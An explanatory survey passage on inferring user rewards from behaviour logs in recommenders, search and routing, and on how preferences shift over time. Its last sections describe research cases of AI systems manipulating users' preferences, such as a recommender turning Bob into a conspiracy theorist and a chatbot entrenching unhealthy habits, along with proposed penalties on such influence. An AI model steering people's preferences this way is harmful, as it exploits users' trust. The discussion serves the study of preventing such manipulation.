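*GraphRAG-IRL* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an inferred reward predicts the next item a user will choose. The state summarises the user's history, and the action is choosing one item from a list of candidates. A neural network assigns each item a reward, and the model assumes that users choose among the candidates by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta$ = 1.

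This is maximum entropy IRL with single-step sessions, which in practice makes it a method for ranking items. The model has no transition distribution or later reward, so it can't estimate how changing one page would affect the rest of a session.

The network's inputs include the genres in the user's history and each item's popularity. Four more come from a graph that links items to their genres and tags, and from users with similar tastes. One of these four is the share of similar users who liked the item.

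The researchers used two public datasets. MovieLens contains film ratings, and they kept 608 users and counted a rating of 4 or more as a choice. KuaiRand comes from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, and there they kept 10,877 users and counted clicks. They hid each user's last chosen item among 99 random ones and asked each method to rank all 100:

| Method | MovieLens: in top 10 | MovieLens: score | KuaiRand: in top 10 | KuaiRand: score |
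|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10.9% | 0.056 | 10.5% | 0.050 |
| Most popular first | 35.7% | 0.198 | 48.3% | 0.265 |
| Logistic regression | 39.3% | 0.223 | 54.8% | 0.301 |
| IRL, weighted sum of features | 39.6% | 0.222 | 53.8% | 0.300 |
| IRL, neural network | 41.5% | 0.237 | 58.9% | 0.336 |
| IRL, neural network and graph features | 45.2% | 0.258 | 61.3% | 0.351 |

The score, NDCG@10, is 1 if the hidden item comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it comes lower. The full reward model scores 15.7% higher than logistic regression on MovieLens and 16.6% higher on KuaiRand.

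Liang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the IRL objective, which compares all the candidates at once, while logistic regression scores each one separately. But IRL with a weighted sum uses the same objective and did no better than logistic regression in their tests, so the objective isn't enough by itself. Testing a neural network that scores candidates separately would show how much the objective adds. The paper reports a version without the objective that scored 0.228 on MovieLens, but logistic regression with the graph features has the same score, so this version probably lacks the neural network too.

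In the full system, a language model then reorders the top 20 items. On a larger MovieLens dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score from 0.292 to 0.341, while GPT-5.2 raised it only to 0.296. On KuaiRand, reordering without a description of the user's tastes lowered the score from 0.351 to 0.246.

### What a hidden item can show

When the hidden item ranks high, the reward function must contain some information about what people choose. But the test is easier than real recommendation because the hidden item competes with only 99 random items. An item in tenth place has nine of those ahead of it, and the same share of the full MovieLens list would put it in about 200th place.

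On KuaiRand, the hidden item is one the user clicked, so a reward function that favours misleading thumbnails would score well if people click on them, even if they are disappointed afterwards.

The MovieLens test comes closer to measuring satisfaction, because users had rated the hidden film at least 4 out of 5. However, the other 99 films are chosen at random, and most people have rated only a small share of the films. The test therefore mainly separates films a person liked from films they may never have seen. More than half of the ratings in the data are below 4, so the researchers could also have checked whether the reward function ranks a person's favourites above films they disliked.

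Good prediction doesn't guarantee a good reward function either, as the experiments by Shah and colleagues showed.

### Driving routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. They inferred rewards for road segments from about 110 million trips and tested them on another 10 million. They knew each trip's destination, as with the Pittsburgh taxis.

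Full maximum entropy IRL is slow on a network with 200 million states, so Barnes and colleagues' algorithm uses it for only the first few steps and assumes that drivers take the single best route after that. With ten such steps, it trained 70% faster than the full method and matched 50.3% of driving routes in nine test cities, against 50.1% for the full method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan like this, considering many routes nearby and approximating the rest, but the difference in accuracy is too small to be much evidence of that.

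The main measure of success was the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the one the driver took. Worldwide, it rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the inferred rewards, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters in the test cities, the gain was about 24%.

Results from the nine cities show where the gain for drivers came from:

| Route chosen by | Exact matches |
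|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Inferred reward, weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Inferred reward, separate value for every segment | 49.3% |
| Separate values and a neural network | 50.3% |

The largest improvement came from giving every road segment its own value. Some of these values correct mistakes in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a good route as private property because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the route anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This reward improves the directions, but it doesn't mean drivers enjoy that segment more than others. If someone corrected the map and kept the reward, the model would overvalue the segment.

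The trips also came from people who were already getting directions from the app. Someone who follows directions out of trust or habit leaves the same record as someone who prefers the route. Although they removed poor-quality trips, Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's true preferences. An exact match shows that the model would have suggested the route the driver took, but the driver may have found it stressful.

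### Comments on YouTube

Most IRL methods assume a reward function exists and then look for it. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) tested whether any reward function could explain what people did before looking for one. It used 140,000 videos posted between 2007 and 2015, and treated the viewers of each category, such as gaming or news, as a single agent.

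The state $x$ is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. There are six actions, which combine a high or low number of comments with mostly likes, mostly dislikes or a balance of the two. Because attention is costly, viewers act on incomplete information. Their behaviour passes the test if some utility function $u$ meets two conditions. One is that no other action would have been better given what they had noticed:

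$$\sum_x p(x \mid a)\big(u(x,b) - u(x,a)\big) \le 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and alternative } b.$$

The other is that viewers couldn't have gained by paying attention in one category the way they did in another.

Ten of the 18 categories passed, and these contained 90% of the videos. The rest failed by small margins. Hoiles and colleagues then used the utility functions to predict commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy. These results depend on leaving the cost of attention almost unrestricted. When the researchers used Shannon's standard measure of information as the cost, only two categories passed.

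They conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos, but these videos may get more comments simply because more people watch them. They report that the number of comments is about $0.023 \times v^{0.88}$, where $v$ is the number of views. This gives 76 comments for 10,000 views, or one per 131 views, and about 4,400 comments for a million views, or one per 228. Each viewer is therefore less likely to comment on a more popular video, even though users as a group appear to prefer it.

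The utility also isn't a valid measure of satisfaction, because the model treats angry viewers as getting what they want. In the part of the study that grouped videos by title and thumbnail, popular videos had higher utility for all six actions, including many comments with mostly dislikes.

### Ratings of AI overviews

Search engines increasingly show an AI overview, a generated summary, above the usual list of results. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected five-point ratings of these overviews, along with data on how users behaved around them. In a laboratory study, 31 people carried out set search tasks and rated the overview after each of 554 queries. For a second dataset, about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine rated the overviews for 6,589 queries, using a questionnaire shown under the overview.

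In ordinary web search, researchers have often treated a visit of more than 30 seconds to a page as a sign of satisfaction. A long visit is harder to interpret as evidence of whether the overview was good. Someone who spends two minutes on a pharmacy's website may have gone there because the overview left out the Sunday hours, or because it gave the hours and also mentioned flu vaccinations, which the person then wanted to read about. The log shows the same long visit in both cases, but it counts against the overview in the first and in its favour in the second.

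Wang and colleagues therefore built a method called STaRS, in which a language model reads the query, the overview and the text of the pages the user saw. It first decides what each action suggests about satisfaction, and then predicts a rating. For the larger dataset they also trained the model on users' ratings. This table compares it with other methods:

| Method | Correlation with ratings: laboratory | Correlation: search engine | Average error: laboratory | Average error: search engine |
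|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on visit length | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Fixed rule based on clicks and new queries | 0.23 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.45 |
| Decision trees trained on behaviour | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Language model that reads only the query and overview (G-Eval-Sat) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| STaRS | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.08 |

The first three methods aren't purely behavioural, because the researchers also gave them a score for the quality of the overview. The methods would probably do worse with behaviour alone.

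Wang and colleagues tested what each source of information contributed by removing one at a time from a version without training. In the laboratory data, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.29 without the user's behaviour and to 0.17 without the text of the overview. In the search engine's data, it fell from 0.41 to 0.35 without the behaviour and to 0.36 without the text. Both the user's behaviour and the text they read therefore add useful evidence.

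The best correlation, 0.46, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. The predictions were off by about one point on the five-point scale.

People who used the commercial engine also gave reasons for their ratings. One person searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for a two-column poster and colour scheme. STaRS inferred from the long viewing time that the overview was too wordy, which matched the person's choice of "Too Verbose". A version with less detailed training inferred from the same viewing time that the overview was comprehensive. Across the test data, STaRS identified at least one of the user's stated reasons in 50% of cases, compared with 40% for the other version.

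This is supervised prediction rather than IRL, because the training data include the answers and no step infers a reward function from choices alone. But the study is relevant to IRL because it shows how much the meaning of an action depends on context. If the state in an IRL model records only that the user kept a page open for two minutes, the model has to give the same reward to the user who was let down and the one who became curious.

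The ratings have limits too. The laboratory study had only 31 people, who searched for answers to someone else's questions. The commercial data come from people who chose to respond and gave little more than one rating each, so the data can't show whether a person rates consistently.

### Questionnaires in a video feed

Kuaishou also asks its users directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that learns from users' answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" while the video plays. The question appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

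Questionnaires appear on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the questionnaires get a click, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, data about clicks and watch time would far outweigh these answers, so the researchers gave the questionnaires a separate part of the model with its own parameters. Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors. The first trains the main ranking on behaviour, and the second trains the separate part on the questionnaires. The third uses the questionnaire answers to push the main ranking towards videos that people call satisfying. The weights on the second and third errors control how much the questionnaires count.

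In a seven-day live test, the company gave the new system to some users and kept the old one for others, using 5.1% of its traffic. It ran the test in two settings:

| Change with the new system | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

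This evaluation measured use and reported satisfaction, and both improved. Engagement can therefore increase without reducing satisfaction, at least when designers include satisfaction in the objective.

The evidence for satisfaction is still narrow. Li, He and colleagues trained and judged the system on the same question, which asks about a single video. Someone might enjoy every video but regret the hour they spent watching, as Kleinberg and colleagues' impulsive user would, and the company would record only satisfied answers. Asking during the video avoids problems with memory but can't capture later regret.

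The researchers checked the questionnaire by comparing people's answers with their behaviour. People who answered "Satisfied" engaged more than usual with the video they were asked about, and people who answered "Dissatisfied" engaged less. This suggests that people weren't answering at random. The answers are most useful when they disagree with behaviour, because if the two always agreed, there would be no reason to ask.

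Low response rates can bias the result as well as make it less precise. If 60% of viewers are satisfied but dissatisfied viewers are three times as likely to answer, satisfied viewers will give only a third of the answers, and a larger sample won't help. Comparing two versions removes much of this bias, unless the new version changes how likely each group is to answer.

Detecting such small effects also requires a lot of data. If 70% of answers are "Satisfied", a relative rise of 0.93% takes the share to about 70.65%. A company would need about 78,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. At one answer per 10,000 views, that is nearly 800 million views per group. A large video platform can run such a test, but most websites don't have enough traffic.

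### What people engage with and what they say they want

On Twitter, now called X, what users engaged with differed from what they said they preferred. The company's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement than when they saw the newest posts first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also preferred the posts the algorithm selected.

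In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, while the researchers also retrieved the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones were:

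| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

The researchers scored the answers as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The standard deviation on this scale can't exceed 1, so a difference of 0.06 standard deviations is equivalent to at most six answers in 100 moving up one step. For political tweets, the difference is equivalent to at most 18 answers in 100 moving down one step. By users' own standards, the algorithm therefore did slightly better than no ranking, but worse for political tweets, even though it kept people on the site for longer.

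Twitter's algorithm treated engagement as evidence of what people want. It didn't use IRL, but an analyst who applied IRL to the same log would usually make the same assumption. If people often reply to political tweets that make them angry, the inferred reward for such tweets would be high.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets shown to each person by that person's answers and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mostly because fewer of them came from the other political side. People may want a feed that confirms what they already think, and a designer who aims only at stated preferences would give them one. Such a feed may satisfy them without being good for them or for public debate.

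The study has several weaknesses. It measured each feed at a single moment. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more of them were Democrats. They judged about 20 tweets in a row, which may have tired them. They also reported what they wanted to see in future, not how satisfied they were with their time on Twitter.

In a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The average correlation between a user's ranking of values and the values in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the values that the algorithm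 made more prominent, the average was −0.15.

People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Epstein and colleagues cite documentation in which Twitter gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

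The figures for replies are uncertain because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, and 6.8% of engagement was replies. In a repeat of the study, the algorithm's choices had a slight positive correlation with Republicans' values, so the mismatch may not apply to everyone. People can also enjoy an argument, so a post that conflicts with their values may still satisfy them. Still, an analyst should probably interpret different actions differently, because a model that counts every interaction as a choice in favour of a post would treat a like and an angry reply as the same evidence.

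### Comparing inferred rewards with users' own ratings

No published study appears to infer a reward function from an interaction log and compare it directly with ratings from the same users. El Asri and colleagues compared rewards with ratings of dialogues, but experts gave those ratings, and the method also used them as input. Li and colleagues compared inferred rewards with true ones only in simulations.

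The closest test comes from robotics. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people demonstrated a task on a grid or in a driving simulation, and a program inferred a reward function and learned how to act. They then rated the program's behaviour rather than their own experience. The paper's method had a higher average rating than the alternatives, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the driving task, people didn't perfectly follow even a reward function they had specified themselves.

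Other work with people gives reasons to expect a gap. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A reward inferred from their own driving would therefore suit them badly as passengers. Something similar could happen when a website acts for its users, for example by opening the next page automatically. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses rewards inferred from expert players to teach other people, warns that these inferred rewards may not represent reward in the usual sense.

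Direct tests are missing partly because of how recommenders are usually evaluated. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) report in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* that most researchers measure how accurately a system predicts choices in existing data. Live tests and user studies are much rarer, and few accuracy measures check whether recommendations respect people's stated preferences.

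Higley and colleagues run POPROX, a platform that has sent personalised newsletters to volunteers since January 2025. Researchers can use it to test their own recommenders and survey readers. They could also use it to infer a reward function from readers' clicks and check that function against ratings not used to infer it.

A simple correlation wouldn't be enough. For the invented help site, maximum entropy IRL gave weights of 0.85 for an answer and −0.41 for an article, and the average ratings were:

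| Session | Total inferred reward | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Article only | −0.41 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Across the 100 sessions, the correlation between the inferred reward and these average ratings is 0.65, higher than any correlation in the study of AI overviews. But the inferred reward implies that users are better off without articles, while the ratings are higher for sessions with an article. A better test would remove the articles for a random group of users, ask both groups for ratings, and see whether satisfaction changes in the direction the reward function predicts.

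## What happens when preferences shift

An inferred reward may match users' ratings today, but both may be out of date in six months. Most of the methods described so far fit one reward function to a whole log, which assumes that users wanted the same things throughout.

Suppose the help site's users open an article in 80% of sessions in the first half of a log and 20% in the second half. Pooling the two halves gives a rate of 50% and an article weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, which suggests that users don't care whether they get an article. But the weight was ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 in the first half and is now −1.39. A designer using the pooled weight to fill one more space on the page would choose an article over a video weighted −0.5, although current users would prefer the video.

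Fitting one weight to the whole log with maximum entropy IRL doesn't reveal the shift, because a weight of 0 reproduces the pooled rate exactly. A simple check is to fit the two halves separately and measure how much more probable the recorded choices become. With only 50 sessions in each half, two weights make the log over 200 million times as probable as one weight does. A shift this large is easy to detect, but finding its cause is much harder.

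### Three causes of the same trace

The analyst should first rule out two simple explanations. The people who liked articles may have left and others taken their place, which the analyst can check by following the same users over time. Or the site may have moved the link, which a good log would record. If the same people really do choose differently on the same page, three explanations remain:

- Their preferences changed by themselves. Someone who read long guides while moving house may not want them afterwards.
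- They learned what they already liked. They never got much from articles, but had to read several to find out.
- The system changed their preferences. After months of quick answers, they lost patience with long texts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a similar example, a recommender whose short, fast videos gradually shorten people's attention spans.

All three explanations fit a fall from 80% to 20%, but they mean different things for satisfaction. If preferences changed, each weight was right in its own period. If users were learning, the +1.39 reflected a mistaken expectation rather than satisfaction. If the system caused the change, the designer also has to ask whether the change was welcome.

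The log alone can't settle this, but other data could help:

| | Preferences changed by themselves | Users learned | The system changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users who join late | Start near 20%, if the cause affects everyone | Start near 80% | Start near 80% |
| A random group kept on a version without quick answers | Falls to 20% | Falls to 20% | Stays near 80% |
| Ratings from users asked to read an article | Fall over time | Low from the start | Fall over time |

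The first row is the weakest test. Personal changes, such as finishing a house move, happen at different times for different people, so late joiners may start near 80% in that case too. The causes can also occur together.

The second row needs random assignment, because people who choose to keep an old version probably differ from those who don't. Kanwal and Tran cite two experiments on Facebook. One altered the feeds of 689,003 users and found small shifts in the emotions they expressed. In the other, run before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies show that a platform's effects on its users can be measured, but neither measured a reward function.

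The third row requires asking a random sample to read an article, because the people who still choose articles late in the log like them most. But the question may affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so the wording matters. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preferences were weak. For these people, there may be no clear difference between discovering a preference and acquiring one.

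Kanwal and Tran model beliefs and preferences as separate quantities that change over time and affect each other. In earlier research, they found that correcting students' mistaken folk theories changed what kind of education the students preferred. So evidence that users have learned something doesn't rule out a change in their preferences.

### Recent windows and constant step sizes

For predicting next week's choices, the cause matters less than having an up-to-date estimate. The simplest approach is to use only the most recent sessions. A short window adapts quickly but is noisy, and a long one is precise but slow. Suppose the article rate drops suddenly from 80% to 20%, so that the true weight is now −1.39:

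| Window | New sessions before the weight turns negative | Weight after 100 new sessions | 95% margin once all sessions are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sessions | 13 | −1.39 | ±0.98 |
| 100 sessions | 51 | −1.39 | ±0.49 |
| 400 sessions | 201 | +0.62 | ±0.25 |
| 1,600 sessions | 801 | +1.17 | ±0.12 |

The middle two columns do not account for chance variation. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many sessions, which also quadruples the delay. A window also discards evidence about rarely visited pages, even if users' opinions of those pages haven't changed.

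Another approach is to adjust the weight a little after every session:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \mu\,(y - p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the user opened an article and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the user would open one, and $\mu$ is the step size. This is the gradient from maximum entropy IRL, applied to one session at a time. If $\mu$ shrinks as the log grows, old sessions keep their influence and the estimate responds slowly to a shift, whereas their influence fades if $\mu$ stays constant.

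A larger step size again makes the weight adapt faster but vary more. With a step size of 0.1, the weight turns negative about 31 sessions after the drop, on average, but later keeps varying by about ±0.44 around the true value. With a step size of 0.01, it varies by only ±0.14 but takes about 310 sessions to turn negative.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* analyses how well a constant step size tracks a reward function that jumps at random between several versions. The result depends on how the step size $\mu$ compares with the rate of jumps, $\eta$:

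- If $\mu$ is much larger than $\eta$, the reward is effectively constant while the algorithm estimates it.
- If the two are similar, the estimate follows the jumps.
- If $\mu$ is much smaller than $\eta$, the estimate approaches an average of all the versions, weighted by how often each occurs.

If users spend half their time with a weight of +1.39 and half with −1.39, and switch too fast for the algorithm to track, the estimate settles around 0, as it did with the pooled log.

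The algorithm doesn't need to know when or how the reward changes, but it does need to observe noisy gradients, meaning the directions in which the agent's learning procedure is adjusting its behaviour. An observer may be able to get these from a machine, but not from a user's clicks. The theorem describes the limit as step sizes approach zero, so a designer can't use it to choose a step size for a real site.

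### Looking for the fewest switches

If preferences change rarely but abruptly, an analyst can look for the moments when they changed. Shehab and colleagues allow a different reward function at every step of a session. This makes the usual ambiguity much worse, because for any recorded behaviour $\pi_t$ and any numbers $\nu_t(s)$, the rewards

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big] + \nu_t(s)$$

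explain it perfectly under the causal entropy model, with $\nu$ equal to 0 at the end of the session. The analyst can choose a new set of numbers for every step, and so make the rewards appear to change constantly.

Shehab and colleagues choose the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards for as long as one unchanging reward function can explain the behaviour. When that becomes impossible, it records a switch and starts again with a new reward function. They prove that this procedure always finds the smallest possible number of switches.

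The method needs a great deal of data. In one test, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps, and its rewards switched five times:

| Recorded trajectories | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

Even 200,000 trajectories provide an average of 8,000 visits to each square at each step. The method missed switches but didn't report any false ones, because it assumes a constant reward unless the data clearly contradict it. It also used a strict confidence level of 99.99%. A lower level would probably detect more real switches, at the risk of reporting false ones.

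A method that favours few switches between rewards suits someone who looks for water and then heads home, but it suits a slow loss of interest less well. For gradual changes, Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward at each step is a different mixture of a few features, and they infer both the features and the weights. They then tested whether the inferred rewards could predict the behaviour of an agent that knew the true rewards in a grid with new barriers, scoring predictions by log-likelihood, where higher is better. Predictions from the true rewards scored −1.250 and those from the inferred rewards −1.252, while those from maximum entropy IRL with a single fixed reward scored −1.324. This was a best case, because the analyst knew the original behaviour exactly.

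### Drift and shocks

An analyst can also penalise the size of changes instead of their number. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, estimates a whole path of preferences by minimising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta_t) + \lambda \sum_{t=2}^{T} d(\theta_t, \theta_{t-1}).$$

$L_t(\theta_t)$ measures how badly the weights $\theta_t$ explain the decisions in period $t$, and $d$ is the distance between the weights in neighbouring periods. A larger $\lambda$ makes the weights change more smoothly over time. Cha developed the method for organisations that divide up scarce resources, such as hospital beds, but an analyst could add the same penalty to maximum entropy IRL.

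The choice of distance $d$ affects which kind of change the method can follow. Suppose the article weight falls from +1.39 to −1.39. If $d$ is the absolute difference, the total penalty is 2.77 whether the fall happens at once or over ten periods. If $d$ is the squared difference, the total penalty is 7.7 for a sudden fall but only 0.77 for one spread evenly over ten periods. The squared penalty therefore tends to spread a sudden change over several periods, so the estimated decline starts too early and ends too late.

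Cha explains why estimating each period separately often produces erratic results, even when each period's data would identify the weights if there were no noise. Suppose nearly everyone who opens a quick answer also opens a video. The log then shows how much people like the pair but little about how much they like each item. The inferred weights might be 2 and −1 one week and −1 and 2 the next, although nobody's preferences have changed. Linking the periods penalizes such swings.

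The full path uses data from after each period as well as before it, so it is most useful for looking back. For live use, Cha proposes an algorithm that updates the weights after every new observation. Its total loss exceeds that of the best moving sequence of weights by at most a multiple of

$$\sqrt{T}\,(1 + V_T),$$

where $V_T$ is the total distance that the comparison sequence moves. After one shift, $V_T$ stops growing and the average excess loss falls towards zero. If preferences move by the same amount in every period, $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound guarantees nothing useful. It also limits the error in explaining decisions rather than the error in the weights, which can still be large when two items almost always appear together.

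Cha tested these ideas on two simplified simulated allocation problems. Linking the periods gave a compromise between a single fixed estimate, which adapted too little, and separate estimates, which varied too much. The analyst still has to choose $\lambda$, just as they would have to choose a window length or step size. One way is to pick the value that gives the best predictions for the next few sessions.

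### How often interests change in real engagement data

The right speed depends on how often preferences really change. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, provide some evidence from social media. They built a test of how well AI assistants use a person's history, based on more than a million engagement events over 30 days. They followed 1,554 sustained interests, such as one user's engagement with one category of content:

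| Pattern | Share of interests |
|---|---|
| Reinforced: the user keeps returning | 77% |
| Diminishing: engagement fades | 13% |
| Emerging: engagement grows into a new focus | 8% |
| Bursty: one short spike | 1% |

About a fifth of these interests therefore grew or faded noticeably within a month, which is a high rate if the designer updates the reward function once a year.

But these are changes in engagement, and a recommender partly controls what people can engage with. If it shows a football fan fewer football videos, the fan will watch fewer and appear to lose interest, while if it keeps showing them, the interest may appear to strengthen. Skips are the most common event in the data, at nearly 64%, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a user may skip something because they are busy.

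The 200 users are also synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset builds each one by sampling events from about ten real people with similar interests. This keeps the overall patterns realistic, but an apparent change in one user could reflect a different mix of people in the sample.

The benchmark also trades off speed against noise. Jiang and colleagues accept a long-term preference only after about 20 explicit actions, such as likes, or 100 implicit ones, such as watching to the end. They accept a short-term interest after three explicit actions or six implicit ones, because it may end before more evidence arrives.

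They also tested whether AI models stop relying on a short-term interest after it ends. GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated interest in 51% of cases when it used Mem0, a commercial memory product that stores short dated facts, and in 26% when it used a written summary that it updated as it read the history. Typical failures included answers about cruise planning or Spanish practice after the user had moved on. Models evidently need more than dates to judge whether a preference still applies.

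### When the system changes what people want

Methods that track changes in a user's preferences also track the changes the system caused. The repeated redesign loop described earlier has this problem. Each round treats the inferred reward as fixed, so it doesn't select redesigns for their effect on preferences. But if a redesign changes preferences by accident, the next round infers the new ones and optimizes for them.

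A system that plans over a long period can have a direct incentive to change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a dynamic-reward MDP, in which the system is the agent and the user's reward function is part of what its actions can change:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the system's action, and $\theta_t$ determines $R_{\theta_t}$, the reward function the user would use to judge events at time $t$. Because $\theta_t$ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, this model, unlike Kanwal and Tran's, doesn't separate learning from a change in preferences.

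In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. The natural Bob values each showing at −100. The influenced Bob values it at +100. Assume that doing nothing is always worth 0 and that Bob starts in his natural state. Over ten steps, the best policy depends on which version of Bob does the judging:

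| Preferences that count | Always show conspiracies | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect use the second row, because they add up clicks, and each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Such a system shows Bob conspiracies despite his initial dislike because doing so leads to nine later rewards. Better inference would not prevent this, because the influenced Bob really does want the conspiracies and an accurate reward function would reflect that. Planning over a shorter period can remove this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can create others.

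Counting only the initial preferences protects Bob here, but it can also preserve preferences he would otherwise lose. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, the best policy is to show him conspiracies forever, because he would lose interest if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns from a user, Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

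Later preferences aren't a reliable guide either. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She eventually eats fast food without guilt and is truly content, but the Alice who made the request would have been horrified. A third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the opposite of Bob's. Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, and an assistant could motivate him to do it, but he would dislike the life once he had it.

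Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function that the person could come to have. Recording the person's preferences in the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which preferences to use when evaluating each event. That decision can't be derived from the mathematics. If we replace the conspiracies with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers could be exactly the same, yet many people would approve of the influence.

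Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that all of them either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. One of the overly cautious objectives accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran point out that it may often be the only policy that does. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer, though they note that people help one another acceptably without one.

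### Limits on influence

A designer can try to limit how far a system moves people's preferences without deciding which preferences are best. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper led by Carroll, tested this idea in simulation. The researchers trained a model of users on past interactions and used it to estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then penalised changes outside a range they considered safe. Safe changes could be, for example, those that would have happened without the recommender's interference. The penalised recommenders avoided manipulating the simulated users and still generated engagement.

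Over ten steps, a penalty of more than 80 per step would remove the incentive to influence Bob. Over 100 steps, influencing him gains 9,800, so the penalty would have to be more than 98 per step.

Kanwal and Tran propose a fixed limit instead of a penalty. They compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the proposed policy $\pi$ with those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

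$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

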